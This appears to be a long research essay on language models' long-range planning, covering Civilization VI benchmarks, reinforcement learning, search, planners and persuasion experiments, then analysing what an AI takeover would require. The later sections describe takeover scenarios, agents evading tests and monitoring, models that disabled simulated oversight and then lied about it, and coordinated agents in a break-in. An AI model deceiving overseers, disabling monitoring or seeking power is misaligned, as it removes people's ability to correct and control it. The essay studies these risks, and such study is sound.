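Another group's benchmark, also called *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), has language models play every part of Civilization VI themselves. The models use 76 tools, which cover everything from moving a unit to checking how close each rival is to winning. A game can last over 300 turns and take thousands of tool calls. A human player sees the map, notifications and rivals' scores at a glance, but a model receives only the information it requests through the tools.

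*I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026), a blog post by one of the researchers, describes a game in which the agent failed to notice a rival's progress. By the middle of the game, the agent seemed to be winning. It had the best trade network on the map, alliances on every border and a diplomatic victory within reach. But France was heading for a cultural victory, which a player wins by drawing in tourists from the rest of the world, and French culture had been spreading through every city for about a hundred turns. The agent would not have learned this from its ordinary work of moving units and running cities. Checking on all the rivals every 20 turns, as the study's instructions recommend, would have given it about five chances to notice.

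The agent missed the threat from France for a hundred turns, and by the time it noticed, it could no longer stop France peacefully. The tools it tried to use in response also failed, which was not entirely its fault. Around turn 305 it destroyed the French city of Toulouse with two nuclear weapons. France still won, by a different kind of victory that the agent failed to stop because it was so focused on preventing the first. In a separate game, an agent playing India built up its science while France spread Catholicism across the map for 76 turns.

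These two games could be unlucky exceptions. In the main study, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.5 played 23 games in total in April 2026. They won three, all through science and in the easier of two scenarios. That is too few to rank the models, and even a competent player would often lose with several rivals in each game.

The models' use of their tools is more informative. Their instructions were to check progress towards victory every 20 turns, but they did so only every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 defeats, a check at least 20 turns before the end would have revealed the threat. In eight of them, the agent made no check during the last 20 turns. It did check in the other 12 and still lost, so, as Andrews and colleagues acknowledge, checking more often might not have saved many games. They also had no people or simple programs play through the same tools, so we don't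 know how often a person with the same restricted view would forget to check.

### Plans that the models did not carry out

The models wrote down their plans for the next five to ten turns in a diary, which let the researchers check whether they followed them. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked out 142 commitments, such as founding a second city, and judged whether the agent had met each one within ten turns. A person who checked 100 of these judgements agreed with 92. The score gives half credit for partial success:

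follow-through = (commitments met + ½ × commitments partly met) / all commitments

GPT-5.4 scored 63.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 65.8% and Opus 4.6 only 48.2%. The agents met some commitments late, which raised the combined score from 57.7% after ten turns to 63.4% after 20. But even after 20 turns, they had done nothing about 27.5% of their commitments. One agent had committed to checking progress towards victory and failed to do so.

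A low follow-through score is not always bad. A player who plans to found a city and then finds an enemy army on the site should change her mind, but this counts as a failure in the score. Opus 4.6 had the lowest score and won two of the three victories, although there were too few games to draw a firm conclusion. The diary entries came from only 13 of the games, and the researchers did not choose them at random.

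A harness could easily fix part of the problem by reporting every rival's progress on a schedule and keeping a list of unfinished commitments in front of the model. The Civilization V tests suggest that this would not be enough to produce a superior strategist. In those tests, the models received a report on victory progress every turn without asking, and reliable software carried out their orders, yet the best of them only matched the built-in AI. The two tests used mostly different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that, besides forgetting checks and abandoning commitments, the models were no better than ordinary at choosing a long-term strategy.

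## Whether better planning needs more search or reinforcement learning

The language models that set strategy in Civilization V did about as well as the game's own software, and no better. A common explanation is that language models lack what made AlphaZero strong, namely search and reinforcement learning. But people use that phrase for at least four different things, and reasoning models already have some of them:

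| What the phrase can mean | Example | Does a reasoning model have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | DeepSeek's training on mathematics and code | Yes, by definition |
| Search within the chain of thought | Trying one approach, finding a fault and trying another | Partly, since nothing keeps track of the alternatives |
| Search by an outside program | Fast Downward, or AlphaZero's tree search | Only if it has tools, in which case it can run such a program or write one |
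| Reinforcement learning on the target task itself | AlphaZero's games against itself | For mathematics and programming, but probably seldom for strategic tasks |

The last row is partly guesswork, because developers rarely publish which tasks they train on.

### One reward for a thousand actions

As Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reasoning training usually rewards only the result. A lucky guess therefore receives the same reward as a sound derivation.

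This becomes a problem when an attempt is a long series of actions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions to run a simulated company and learns only at the end whether it made a profit. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, DeepSeek's method gives every action in those 4 an advantage of about +1.7, even a discount that nearly bankrupted the company. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) points out that training also suppresses useful actions in failed attempts.

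These errors average out over many attempts, but slowly. Suppose one early decision raises the chance of a profit from 20% to 30%, and half of the attempts include it. The expected difference between the two halves reaches twice its standard error after about 300 attempts. If the decision adds only one percentage point, that takes about 26,000. Training can work without a reliable estimate of each action's effect, because it adds up many weak signals. But learning is slow, because most actions in a long plan have small effects that are hard to separate from the noise.

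Success may also be too rare to learn from. If a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts, about 85% of groups of 16 attempts will contain no success, and DeepSeek's method learns nothing from those groups.

### New ability or more reliable ability

Even where the reward works well, researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or makes its existing ones more reliable. Their usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p,

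pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model might solve one problem in 10% of its attempts and another in 2%. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, the model's average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the untrained model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the untrained ones overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not explain the result, because when the researchers read the chains of thought for some of the problems that were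 most rarely solved, they found at least one sound derivation for most of them. Training a small model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, by contrast, did widen the range of problems it could solve. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning mostly helps a model find solutions it could already produce, and makes its solutions somewhat less varied.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling pass@256 does not prove a model has learned nothing new. Their training makes eight attempts at each problem, and if one succeeds, the estimated success rate is one in eight. At that rate, 256 attempts are practically certain to include a success. More training on that problem cannot raise its pass@256, but it still narrows the model's range of solutions. In their run, most of the later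 training was wasted in this way. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the data, success on a single attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the untrained model's on difficult tests. This is good evidence that the narrowing depends on which problems are used in training. After ordinary training, the model also solved some problems that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts. This is weaker evidence, because a problem with a 0.3% chance of success per attempt goes unsolved in 256 attempts almost half the time, and could then seem newly solvable by luck.

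Yue and colleagues suggested that models might learn more from acting over several turns. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* They trained a small model to answer questions with a search tool, including questions where the second search depends on the result of the first. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the trained model solved five that the untrained model could not, and failed one that the untrained model solved. They call this a substantial expansion, but a difference this small could easily be chance. They describe the gain as specific to dependent searches, although the counts were the same for questions with independent searches.

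*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that trained models stayed ahead of untrained ones as the number of attempts increased. To find out why, the researchers compared a small model's next actions in the same situations before and after training. The trained model chose better than the untrained one only 42.8% of the time in a game about crossing a frozen lake, and 46.8% of the time in a programming task. But when the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, the trained model chose better about two-thirds of the time. Starting from such a mistake, it completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% before training.

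So the training mainly taught the model to recover from mistakes. This is valuable in software, where an agent can usually undo a change, but much less valuable when moves are irreversible. The trained model's advantage also shrank or disappeared when it had few turns, because recovering takes extra turns.

For long plans, I would not make too much of the line between new ability and reliability.

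A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, and cannot correct its mistakes, will complete a 200-step plan less than once in a billion attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 99.9% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time. Training can therefore make a plan feasible even when the model could already produce each correct step. Greater reliability helps less when a plan depends on an idea that the model would almost never propose. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, suggests that reinforcement learning may produce new behaviour mainly on problems at the edge of what a model can already do.

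### Chess without search at the board

A chess program can play strongly without searching during the game, as DeepMind's *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) showed. The researchers took positions from 10 million online games and had the chess engine Stockfish evaluate every legal move, which produced 15 billion evaluations. At about a twentieth of a second each, these would have taken a single machine about 8,864 days. The researchers trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations. The network chooses a move from its predictions, without examining any line of play. It reached a rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess at blitz, a fast form of chess that favors the network because it can choose moves almost immediately.

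Search is therefore unnecessary at the board, but it was essential in training, because Stockfish searched to produce the evaluations. The same goes for BT4, a network from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that it plays at grandmaster level without search, but BT4 learned through self-play with tree search, as AlphaZero did. (The paper's own games are five wins against a player rated over 2100, which is well short of a grandmaster.)

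Search also makes it easier to assign credit to individual decisions. AlphaZero compares the possible moves at each position, so its network gets a training signal from every move as well as from the final result. A language model learning to run a company has no equivalent of the chess engine Stockfish to rate each decision.

### How systematically a chain of thought explores

A reasoning model's only record of what it has already tried is its own text. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) concluded in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* that the several reasoning models they examined wander through possible solutions instead of exploring them systematically. The models took invalid steps, repeated what they had already tried and drew conclusions that their own reasoning did not support. They could seem competent on simple tasks but did much worse on more complex ones. The models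 tested date from early 2025, and newer ones may wander less.

In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) found that models chose more consistently, though on much smaller problems. They tested four open models on puzzles in which five items each take a different value. Rules exclude some combinations, leaving two, four or six correct solutions. The models usually favoured one solution. On puzzles with six solutions, the favourite made up 58–72% of the correct answers, compared with 26% if the models had chosen evenly.

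The favourite solution was often the one that a simple search would reach first. This search starts with the item that has the fewest possible values, tries those values in the order given and goes back when it gets stuck. On puzzles where a search in name order would reach a different solution, the three main models matched the simple search in 42–48% of their answers and the name-order search in only 11–16%. Changing the order in which the puzzle listed the values also changed the favourite.

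Hou and Tang note that this describes the answers, not the computation behind them. A model might start with the item that the rules mention most often, which in these puzzles is the same item. Puzzles with five items are also weak evidence about plans with hundreds of steps. But the tendency to repeat one favourite solution matters for planning, because a model asked for ten plans may produce the same plan several times. The models could find the neglected solutions when extra clues ruled out the others, and shuffling the presentation made their answers much more varied with little loss of accuracy. A harness could easily shuffle the presentation of a planning problem in the same way.

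Some search may also take place without any text. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a model that reasons in its internal activations instead of in words. On multiple-choice questions, the model favoured one answer and then moved away from it in 32% of cases, and it was more accurate in those cases. However, choosing between a few given answers is much easier than finding a plan.

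Developers can also use a separate search program to guide a model's reasoning. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how such a program can treat the text so far as a state and the next reasoning step as an action, and then explore a tree of partial arguments. But the program needs a way to tell which unfinished arguments are promising.

### Writing the search as code

A language model that can program can use software to search instead of searching in its own text. In *SokoBench*, models described a puzzle and passed it to an existing planner, but models can also improve the planner itself. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, asked models to write heuristics, the estimates of distance to the goal that guide a planner's search. For each of eight domains, a model wrote 25 heuristics as Python functions. The researchers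 tested them on small training tasks and used the best one on much larger test tasks.

The simple heuristic that DeepSeek's R1 wrote for Blocksworld adds one for each misplaced block, plus two for every block on top of it. In the three-block puzzle with C on A, lifting C lowers this estimate by two because it frees A, while lifting B does not lower it. The planner therefore correctly lifts C first, whereas the general-purpose FF heuristic would have led it to the wrong first move.

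| Heuristic | Tasks solved, of 720 |
|---|---|
| Written by R1 | 373 |
| Best heuristic learned from training tasks | 371 |
| Best traditional heuristic in Fast Downward | 324 |
| Written by DeepSeek's V3 | 283 |
| FF, in the same Python planner that R1's heuristics used | 243 |

The Python planner is much slower than Fast Downward, which makes R1's result more impressive. All the plans are valid, because a bad heuristic can only slow the search down. The experiments cost about $7 in total. R1 and V3 share a base model, but only R1 had reasoning training, so the 90-task gap between them is also fairly direct evidence that reasoning training helps. Most of that gap comes from Blocksworld and Spanner, and V3's heuristic did better in Childsnack.

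Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, went further and had models write policies, programs that look at the current state and name the next action, with no search among alternatives. They compared the policies with LAMA on 90 problems from each of ten domains:

| Domain | LAMA | Policy alone | Policy, or policy with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | 30 | 90 | 90 |
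| Blocksworld | 61 | 90 | 90 |
| Transport | 66 | 90 | 90 |
| Rovers | 67 | 12 | 35 |
| Sokoban | 40 | 0 | 34 |
| Floortile | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| All ten domains | 557 | 563 | 630 |

The last column uses whichever version did better on small training problems. The policies alone roughly tied with LAMA overall, but they solved every problem in six domains and hardly any in some others. A policy works when the model has learned a routine, and is useless in Sokoban, where the planner has to try things and back out of dead ends. Transport does have a workable routine, but it can produce long plans. Some of the policy's plans had up to 100 times the cost of LAMA's, partly because the policy sometimes took random actions and then undid them.

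Together, these two studies make it hard to argue that a language model cannot plan because it lacks a search algorithm, since it can write one, or most of one, for a few dollars. But both methods start from a PDDL file in which someone has stated every rule. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) instead describes tasks in an ordinary programming language, which can express some problems that are awkward to write in PDDL, but it still requires the rules to be known.

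### Simulators, rewards and many trials

Search needs a simulator to predict results and a way to score them. Learning through self-play needs both, as well as a very large number of trials. AlphaZero played 44 million games, which would have taken about 120,000 years at one game a day.

Outside games, these conditions hold best in programming and mathematics, where a computer can run a program or check an answer quickly and repeatedly. Reasoning training has also worked best in these subjects. Factories and delivery networks come fairly close to meeting the conditions, because people can write down most of the rules. Companies, elections and negotiations do not meet them, because the result depends on how people react.

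Developers can build simulators of such things, as Chen and colleagues did for CEO-Bench, but someone has to decide how the simulated customers behave. *Business Arena* (2026), another business benchmark, notes that real markets have hidden information, changing conditions and no single right course of action, while simpler environments are easier to score but leave out much of what makes business difficult. A model trained in a simplified market may learn that market's quirks instead of how to run a company. Self-play has a similar weakness in tasks that involve people, because copies of a model do not behave like people. To address this, Cicero's developers also used transcripts of human games.

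A model could instead learn to predict consequences itself, much as LeCun proposes. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) trains language models both to act and to forecast the effects of actions several steps ahead, on tasks such as household chores, online shopping and customer service. But a planner that searches using faulty predictions will tend to pick plans that look good because of the errors.

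Nobody can therefore simply repeat AlphaZero's method for strategic tasks in the real world. Planning without a simulator is still possible, since people run companies after a few years of experience, without being able to replay their decisions.

### Training on longer tasks

Much of the 2026 research on agents was about making reinforcement learning work on longer tasks. In April, the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) noted that researchers had tested methods of assigning credit only on attempts of 5 to 30 turns. By October, *Long-MDR* (2026) had reached 75 turns with agents that use text and images to research a question. When attempts were simply made longer, the reward at first rose extremely slowly, because a weak model spent its turns on useless exploration, and later the model stopped trying new approaches too early. *Long-MDR* addressed these problems by having the model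 learn from a teacher first, lengthening the attempts gradually and intervening when exploration collapsed.

Even 75 turns is very short compared with a simulated year on Vending-Bench 2, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. But the large AI companies may well train on much longer tasks than academics do, and their models' results on week-long software tasks suggest that some of them have found a way to do so.

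Several methods aim to assign credit more sensibly. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) has the model look back from a successful outcome and judge which actions helped. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the model summarises its progress as it goes and cites the turns it considers critical. Training then compares those turns across successful and failed attempts and gives them extra weight. Both methods depend on the model's own judgement of what mattered, which is a weakness if the training is meant to fix poor judgement.

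Another approach is to reward progress along the way. *Tev* (2026) provides 1,170 training environments in seven domains, each with a measure of the agent's progress, so each step towards the goal earns an immediate reward. An open model with 27 billion parameters, trained this way, matched GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on a set of computing and mathematical science tasks, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. This suggests that training on the right kind of task can compensate for much less general ability. However, the training data were closely related to the test, and computing tasks have milestones that a program can check.

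In business, even an obvious measure of progress, such as cash in the bank, can easily mislead. In Claude Fable 5's best run on CEO-Bench, the company's cash fell by more than a third in the first month as the model invested in growth. A reward for rising cash would have discouraged the decisions that paid off later.

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) deals with delay more directly. Its simulated businesses can be reset to any morning between day 60 and day 85 and run forward from there four times, with the same history and the same future random events. If one run ends with more money than another, the difference must come from the model's decisions after that morning. This removes much of the noise that makes it slow to learn which decisions deserve credit. The researchers used this method to train an open model on four businesses and kept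 a separate business sealed for the final test.

Exact replay and a reward that everyone accepts are possible only in a simulator. *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes credit assignment as largely unsolved when the reward is uncertain, subjective or indefinitely delayed, as it usually is in politics and much of business.

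## What a takeover would require of planning

People who doubt that language models could take over often point to their weakness at long-range strategy. Their argument has three premises:

1. A takeover requires long-range planning against opponents who respond.
2. Language models cannot plan in this way.
3. Only added search or reinforcement learning could give them the ability.

If all this is true, a language model might talk people into helping with a takeover, but some other kind of AI would have to plan it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the wider case for concern about AI into six premises. Splitting the argument here into its three premises is also useful, because an argument that depends on several premises is weaker than it looks. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all three only about a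 51% chance.

### Strategising as a decisive ability

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave planning a central place in takeover scenarios. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control: improving its own intelligence, strategising, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. By strategising he means achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition. He counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation.

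In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build an AI that gets better at improving itself until it does most of the work of its own improvement. After developing any superpowers it lacked, it forms a robust long-term plan and prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly. Finally, it carries out the plan in the open. On this account, an AI that is good at AI research but poor at strategy is still dangerous, because it could use its research skill to become a better strategist.

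The aim of a takeover plan is a "decisive strategic advantage", which EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. Gaining this advantage may be much harder than threatening to destroy the world, because the winner might also have to be safe from later attacks.

*Not all capabilities will be created equal* sets a lower threshold for danger, claiming that existential risks from AI will come no sooner than agents with human-level strategic ability, and probably soon after them. This ability includes predicting what people and groups will do, persuading them, delegating, building coalitions, and planning and gathering resources over years. One reason to take the lower threshold seriously is that human plotters have seized countries without outthinking everyone in them. But nobody has seized the world, so an AI with only human-level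 strategy would probably need some other advantage, such as speed or a very large number of copies.

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and resist human control, whether or not reinforcement learning produced them. They also think that testing is unlikely to reveal the danger in a sufficiently capable agent. One reason is that an agent that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. They therefore want governments to forbid developers from building such agents and to strictly control the resources for building them.

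This argument is about motive, so it does not show that a long-term planner would succeed. But it means that the source of a model's planning ability matters less than it might seem, because a language model that learned to plan without any added search would have the same incentive. *Position* (2025) argues that regulators should judge AI agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously, a rule that would also apply however an agent had learned to plan.

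### Whether long plans pay in an unpredictable world

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022) accept that AI may far surpass people in many fields, and that someone may build an AI that plans years ahead. They deny that such an AI would have much advantage over human opponents with AI tools of their own. These tools would do short tasks whose results people could check, such as writing software. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and the other run entirely by AI, and see no good reason to expect the second to win.

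Their main reason is that the world is too unpredictable. A complicated weather model is much better than a simple one over a few days but loses its advantage over a long enough period. They expect the same of forecasts about economies and countries, so that beyond some horizon a more intelligent planner would predict no better than someone using a rule of thumb.

Barak and Edelman argue that leadership doesn't depend mainly on processing information quickly, and they cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and members of parliament about 0.7, while doctors scored 1.2. If leadership did depend mainly on processing speed, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

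The test scores are weak evidence about AI because they cover only the range of human ability, and an AI far outside that range might have advantages that never show up in comparisons between people. Barak and Edelman expect no such jump in ability. They compare intelligence to computing, where simple machines above a certain threshold can all compute the same things given enough time and memory, and they think humanity crossed a similar threshold long ago. Even if they are right, an AI could win by having more resources, for example by running many fast copies.

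One reader commented on the essay, pointing out that an AI needs only one long-range plan that works, so sceptics would have to show that every such plan fails. Another objected that many scientists and engineers plan further ahead than leaders do. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, whereas many chief executives are thinking about the next quarter.

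An unpredictable world would ruin most plans of the kind Barak and Edelman have in mind, elaborate trees of moves and countermoves that they call "three-dimensional chess". But it would do much less harm to a planner that gathers money, allies and computing power, which are useful whatever happens, and makes a new plan whenever something changes. People with AI advisers could do the same, but they would have to understand and trust the advice, and the advisers would have to stay on their side.

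Barak and Edelman's claim in the essay that reinforcement learning had had very little success outside games and other simple settings was true before reasoning models but is now outdated. Their prediction that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive fits the results of 2026 well, since models finish week-long software tasks but mostly lose money in simulated companies. This does not confirm their explanation, because developers can also train models much more easily on software, where a program can check the results.

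If skill at long-range planning gives an AI little advantage, lacking it is only a small handicap. The outcome of a takeover attempt would then depend more on hacking, research and speed, where Barak and Edelman expect AI to be very strong. Their essay is therefore a good argument against fearing a master strategist, but it gives little support to the idea that language models' poor planning keeps us safe.

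### Losing control without a master plan

People could also lose control without any AI planning it. Suppose companies and governments hand over one decision after another to AI because it is cheaper and faster, and those that hold back fall behind their competitors. Each step looks sensible at the time. Eventually people may depend on systems that they no longer understand and cannot switch off without serious harm, even though each system only did its assigned task.

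Humanity's rise over other animals is a partial precedent for a takeover that nobody planned. Barak and Edelman suggest that this rise owed more to people's ability to pass on knowledge than to the intelligence of any individual.

The objection that people would notice a takeover and react is stronger in some cases than in others. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one participant imagined a program that can only trade shares but does it so well that it collects a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would close its stock markets first. This is a good reply for share trading, which most people could do without for a while. It is less convincing where stopping the AI would do immediate harm, as with an electricity grid or a payment system, or where the people who could stop it are making money from it.

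In a faster version of this story, AI systems interfere with human control whenever it gets in the way of a task. In laboratory tests, models instructed to achieve a goal at all costs have switched off simulated monitoring and then made false statements about what they had done. That requires only a few steps of planning. Many copies could do this in many organisations at once, and they might help each other. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. This is evidence that agents can coordinate, but not that they had a long-range plan.

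How much long-range planning a takeover would require depends heavily on the opposition. An AI that took whatever it could would soon alarm attentive governments. To get past them, it would have to hide its aims, choose its moment and prepare for their response. It would need much less planning if people were inattentive or already too dependent on AI to resist.

### What language models can already plan

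Models differ so much from one kind of plan to another that "language models cannot plan in this way" is partly true and partly false:

| Kind of plan | Best results so far | Similar work in a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has stated all the rules | Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more competition tasks than the strongest planner in the same study | Scheduling computers, supplies and payments |
| Long, but a program can check the result | GPT-6 Astra finishes software tasks that take a person about a week | Hacking, writing software, AI research |
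| Opponents and hidden information | Models play chess like strong amateurs, lose to a poker program and mostly lose money in a simulated company | Dealing with governments, companies and the public |

The last row matters most for a takeover, and the models are weakest there. However, most of this evidence compares them with specialised programs or fixed rules rather than with people. No experienced managers have run the simulated company for comparison.

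Strength at one kind of work can also make up for weakness at another. An AI that hacks well could read its opponents' messages instead of guessing what they intend. Much of the difficulty of strategic planning comes from hidden information, so a model's poker results may be a poor predictor of how well it would plan with access to that information.

Besides planning, an AI would have to deceive and persuade people, infer what they believe and want, recognise when they are testing it, evade monitoring, and keep copies of itself running when people try to shut it down. Experts do not agree on which combination of these abilities would be enough for loss of control. Experts who reviewed the evidence at the start of 2026 found early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would allow it. They judged that agents reliably failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and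 often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Models also could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computers, and an AI would probably have to pass them to copy itself widely.

The judgement about longer tasks quickly became outdated, at least for software. The reviewers also stressed that an AI would have to use many abilities in sequence, over a long period and in the real world, where it cannot start again. That part of the assessment has held up better, because models still do this poorly. Models that could write excellent programs failed to check on their rivals in Civilization VI and ran a real café at a loss.

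### A planner without a simulator

Reasoning models have already been trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and they can write or run a search program if given tools. If they still need "added" search or reinforcement learning, that must mean something more, such as a separate planner like AlphaZero's or long training on strategic tasks.

A planner like AlphaZero has to know which moves are possible and what each one leads to. In politics nobody can write a program that supplies this exactly, and an approximate simulator is useful only for looking a short way ahead. Suppose it predicts each reaction from the other side correctly 90% of the time, or 70% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that a whole sequence of moves turns out as predicted is then:

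| Reactions to predict | 90% accurate | 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 34% |
| 10 | 35% | 3% |
| 20 | 12% | 0.1% |

A chess engine can benefit from looking 20 moves ahead because its simulator makes no mistakes. A political planner would have no such simulator, so it would gain little from searching that far ahead. It would do better to look a few steps ahead, act, see what happens and plan again, which takes very little search.

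A language model is the most obvious source of an approximate simulator for predicting how a minister or a board of directors will react, since it has learned from a vast amount of writing by and about such people. Barak and Edelman themselves suggest that generative models could simulate the effects of decisions for human leaders.

A planner that depended on a language model to handle politics would not be a separate kind of AI in any important sense. In Diplomacy, Cicero's planning module could rely on a fixed board and a short rulebook. In politics, the language model would have to suggest the possible moves, predict the reactions and judge how good the result was. The search program would only keep track of the alternatives, which an ordinary harness can do for a reasoning model. Specialised planners would still help with parts of a takeover that have clear rules, such as moving supplies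 or attacking a computer network whose layout is known, and a language model could use them as tools.

Barak and Edelman also give a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning can teach long-range strategy. If an agent is rewarded only at the end, and every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of getting a useful signal shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1% risk per step, about 0.7% of attempts would avoid a dead end for 500 steps.

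Developers have since found partial ways around this problem, including rewards for partial progress and simulated businesses that they can rewind. Barak and Edelman expected powerful AI to come from training on short tasks, but developers now have a strong commercial reason to train on longer ones. Such training seems the most likely way for language models to become better strategists. It would extend the training that produced reasoning models and would not require a different kind of AI. No one yet knows whether skills learned in a simulated company would carry over to real institutions.

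### Persuasion as a separate job

In the proposed division of labour, language models would persuade and another system would plan, much as in Cicero. The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation, usually about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to.

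Ordinary people who were paid to persuade moved opinions by 4.7 points more than a chat about something unrelated to politics did. Professional canvassers moved them by 6.9 points, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. After about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, the debaters reached 9.7 points, but the AI still beat them by 4.1. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21.

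This is evidence against Barak and Edelman's scepticism about manipulation, which they illustrate with the difficulty of talking a dog out of a bone. But the dog badly wants the bone, and few of the participants can have cared that much about a policy proposal or a pound. An official who controls a data centre would have far more to lose by giving in than they did.

The AI also seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When held to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Making many claims takes no strategy, so the AI's advantage here is not evidence that it could plan a campaign.

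The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, most of them about ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

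A real campaign could talk to the same people repeatedly, but Hackenburg and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether this would sustain the effects or make them accumulate. They also leave open how well the AI would persuade when the stakes are high, in speech or face to face, or against persuaders the audience already knows and trusts. Each conversation in their experiments had only one persuader, whereas in a real campaign the other side would respond, perhaps using the same AI. A takeover might also depend on persuading a few particular people, which would make tailoring messages to them important, but the evidence on whether tailoring works is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation made little difference.

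People also did the planning. The debaters picked the policy proposals, and the researchers found the audience and told the AI to persuade by providing information, the method that had worked best in earlier research. An AI running its own campaign would have to decide whom to approach and in what order, what to ask of them, and what to do when someone exposed it. These strategic decisions depend on the same knowledge of people that persuasion does, so handing them to a separate planner would be awkward.

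But a persuasive AI could also make up for poor planning by recruiting people who plan well, as politicians do when they hire campaign managers. The agents that ran Andon Labs' shop and café have already interviewed and hired human staff. An AI that relied on others for a takeover strategy would still have to find strategists willing to help and judge which of them to believe.
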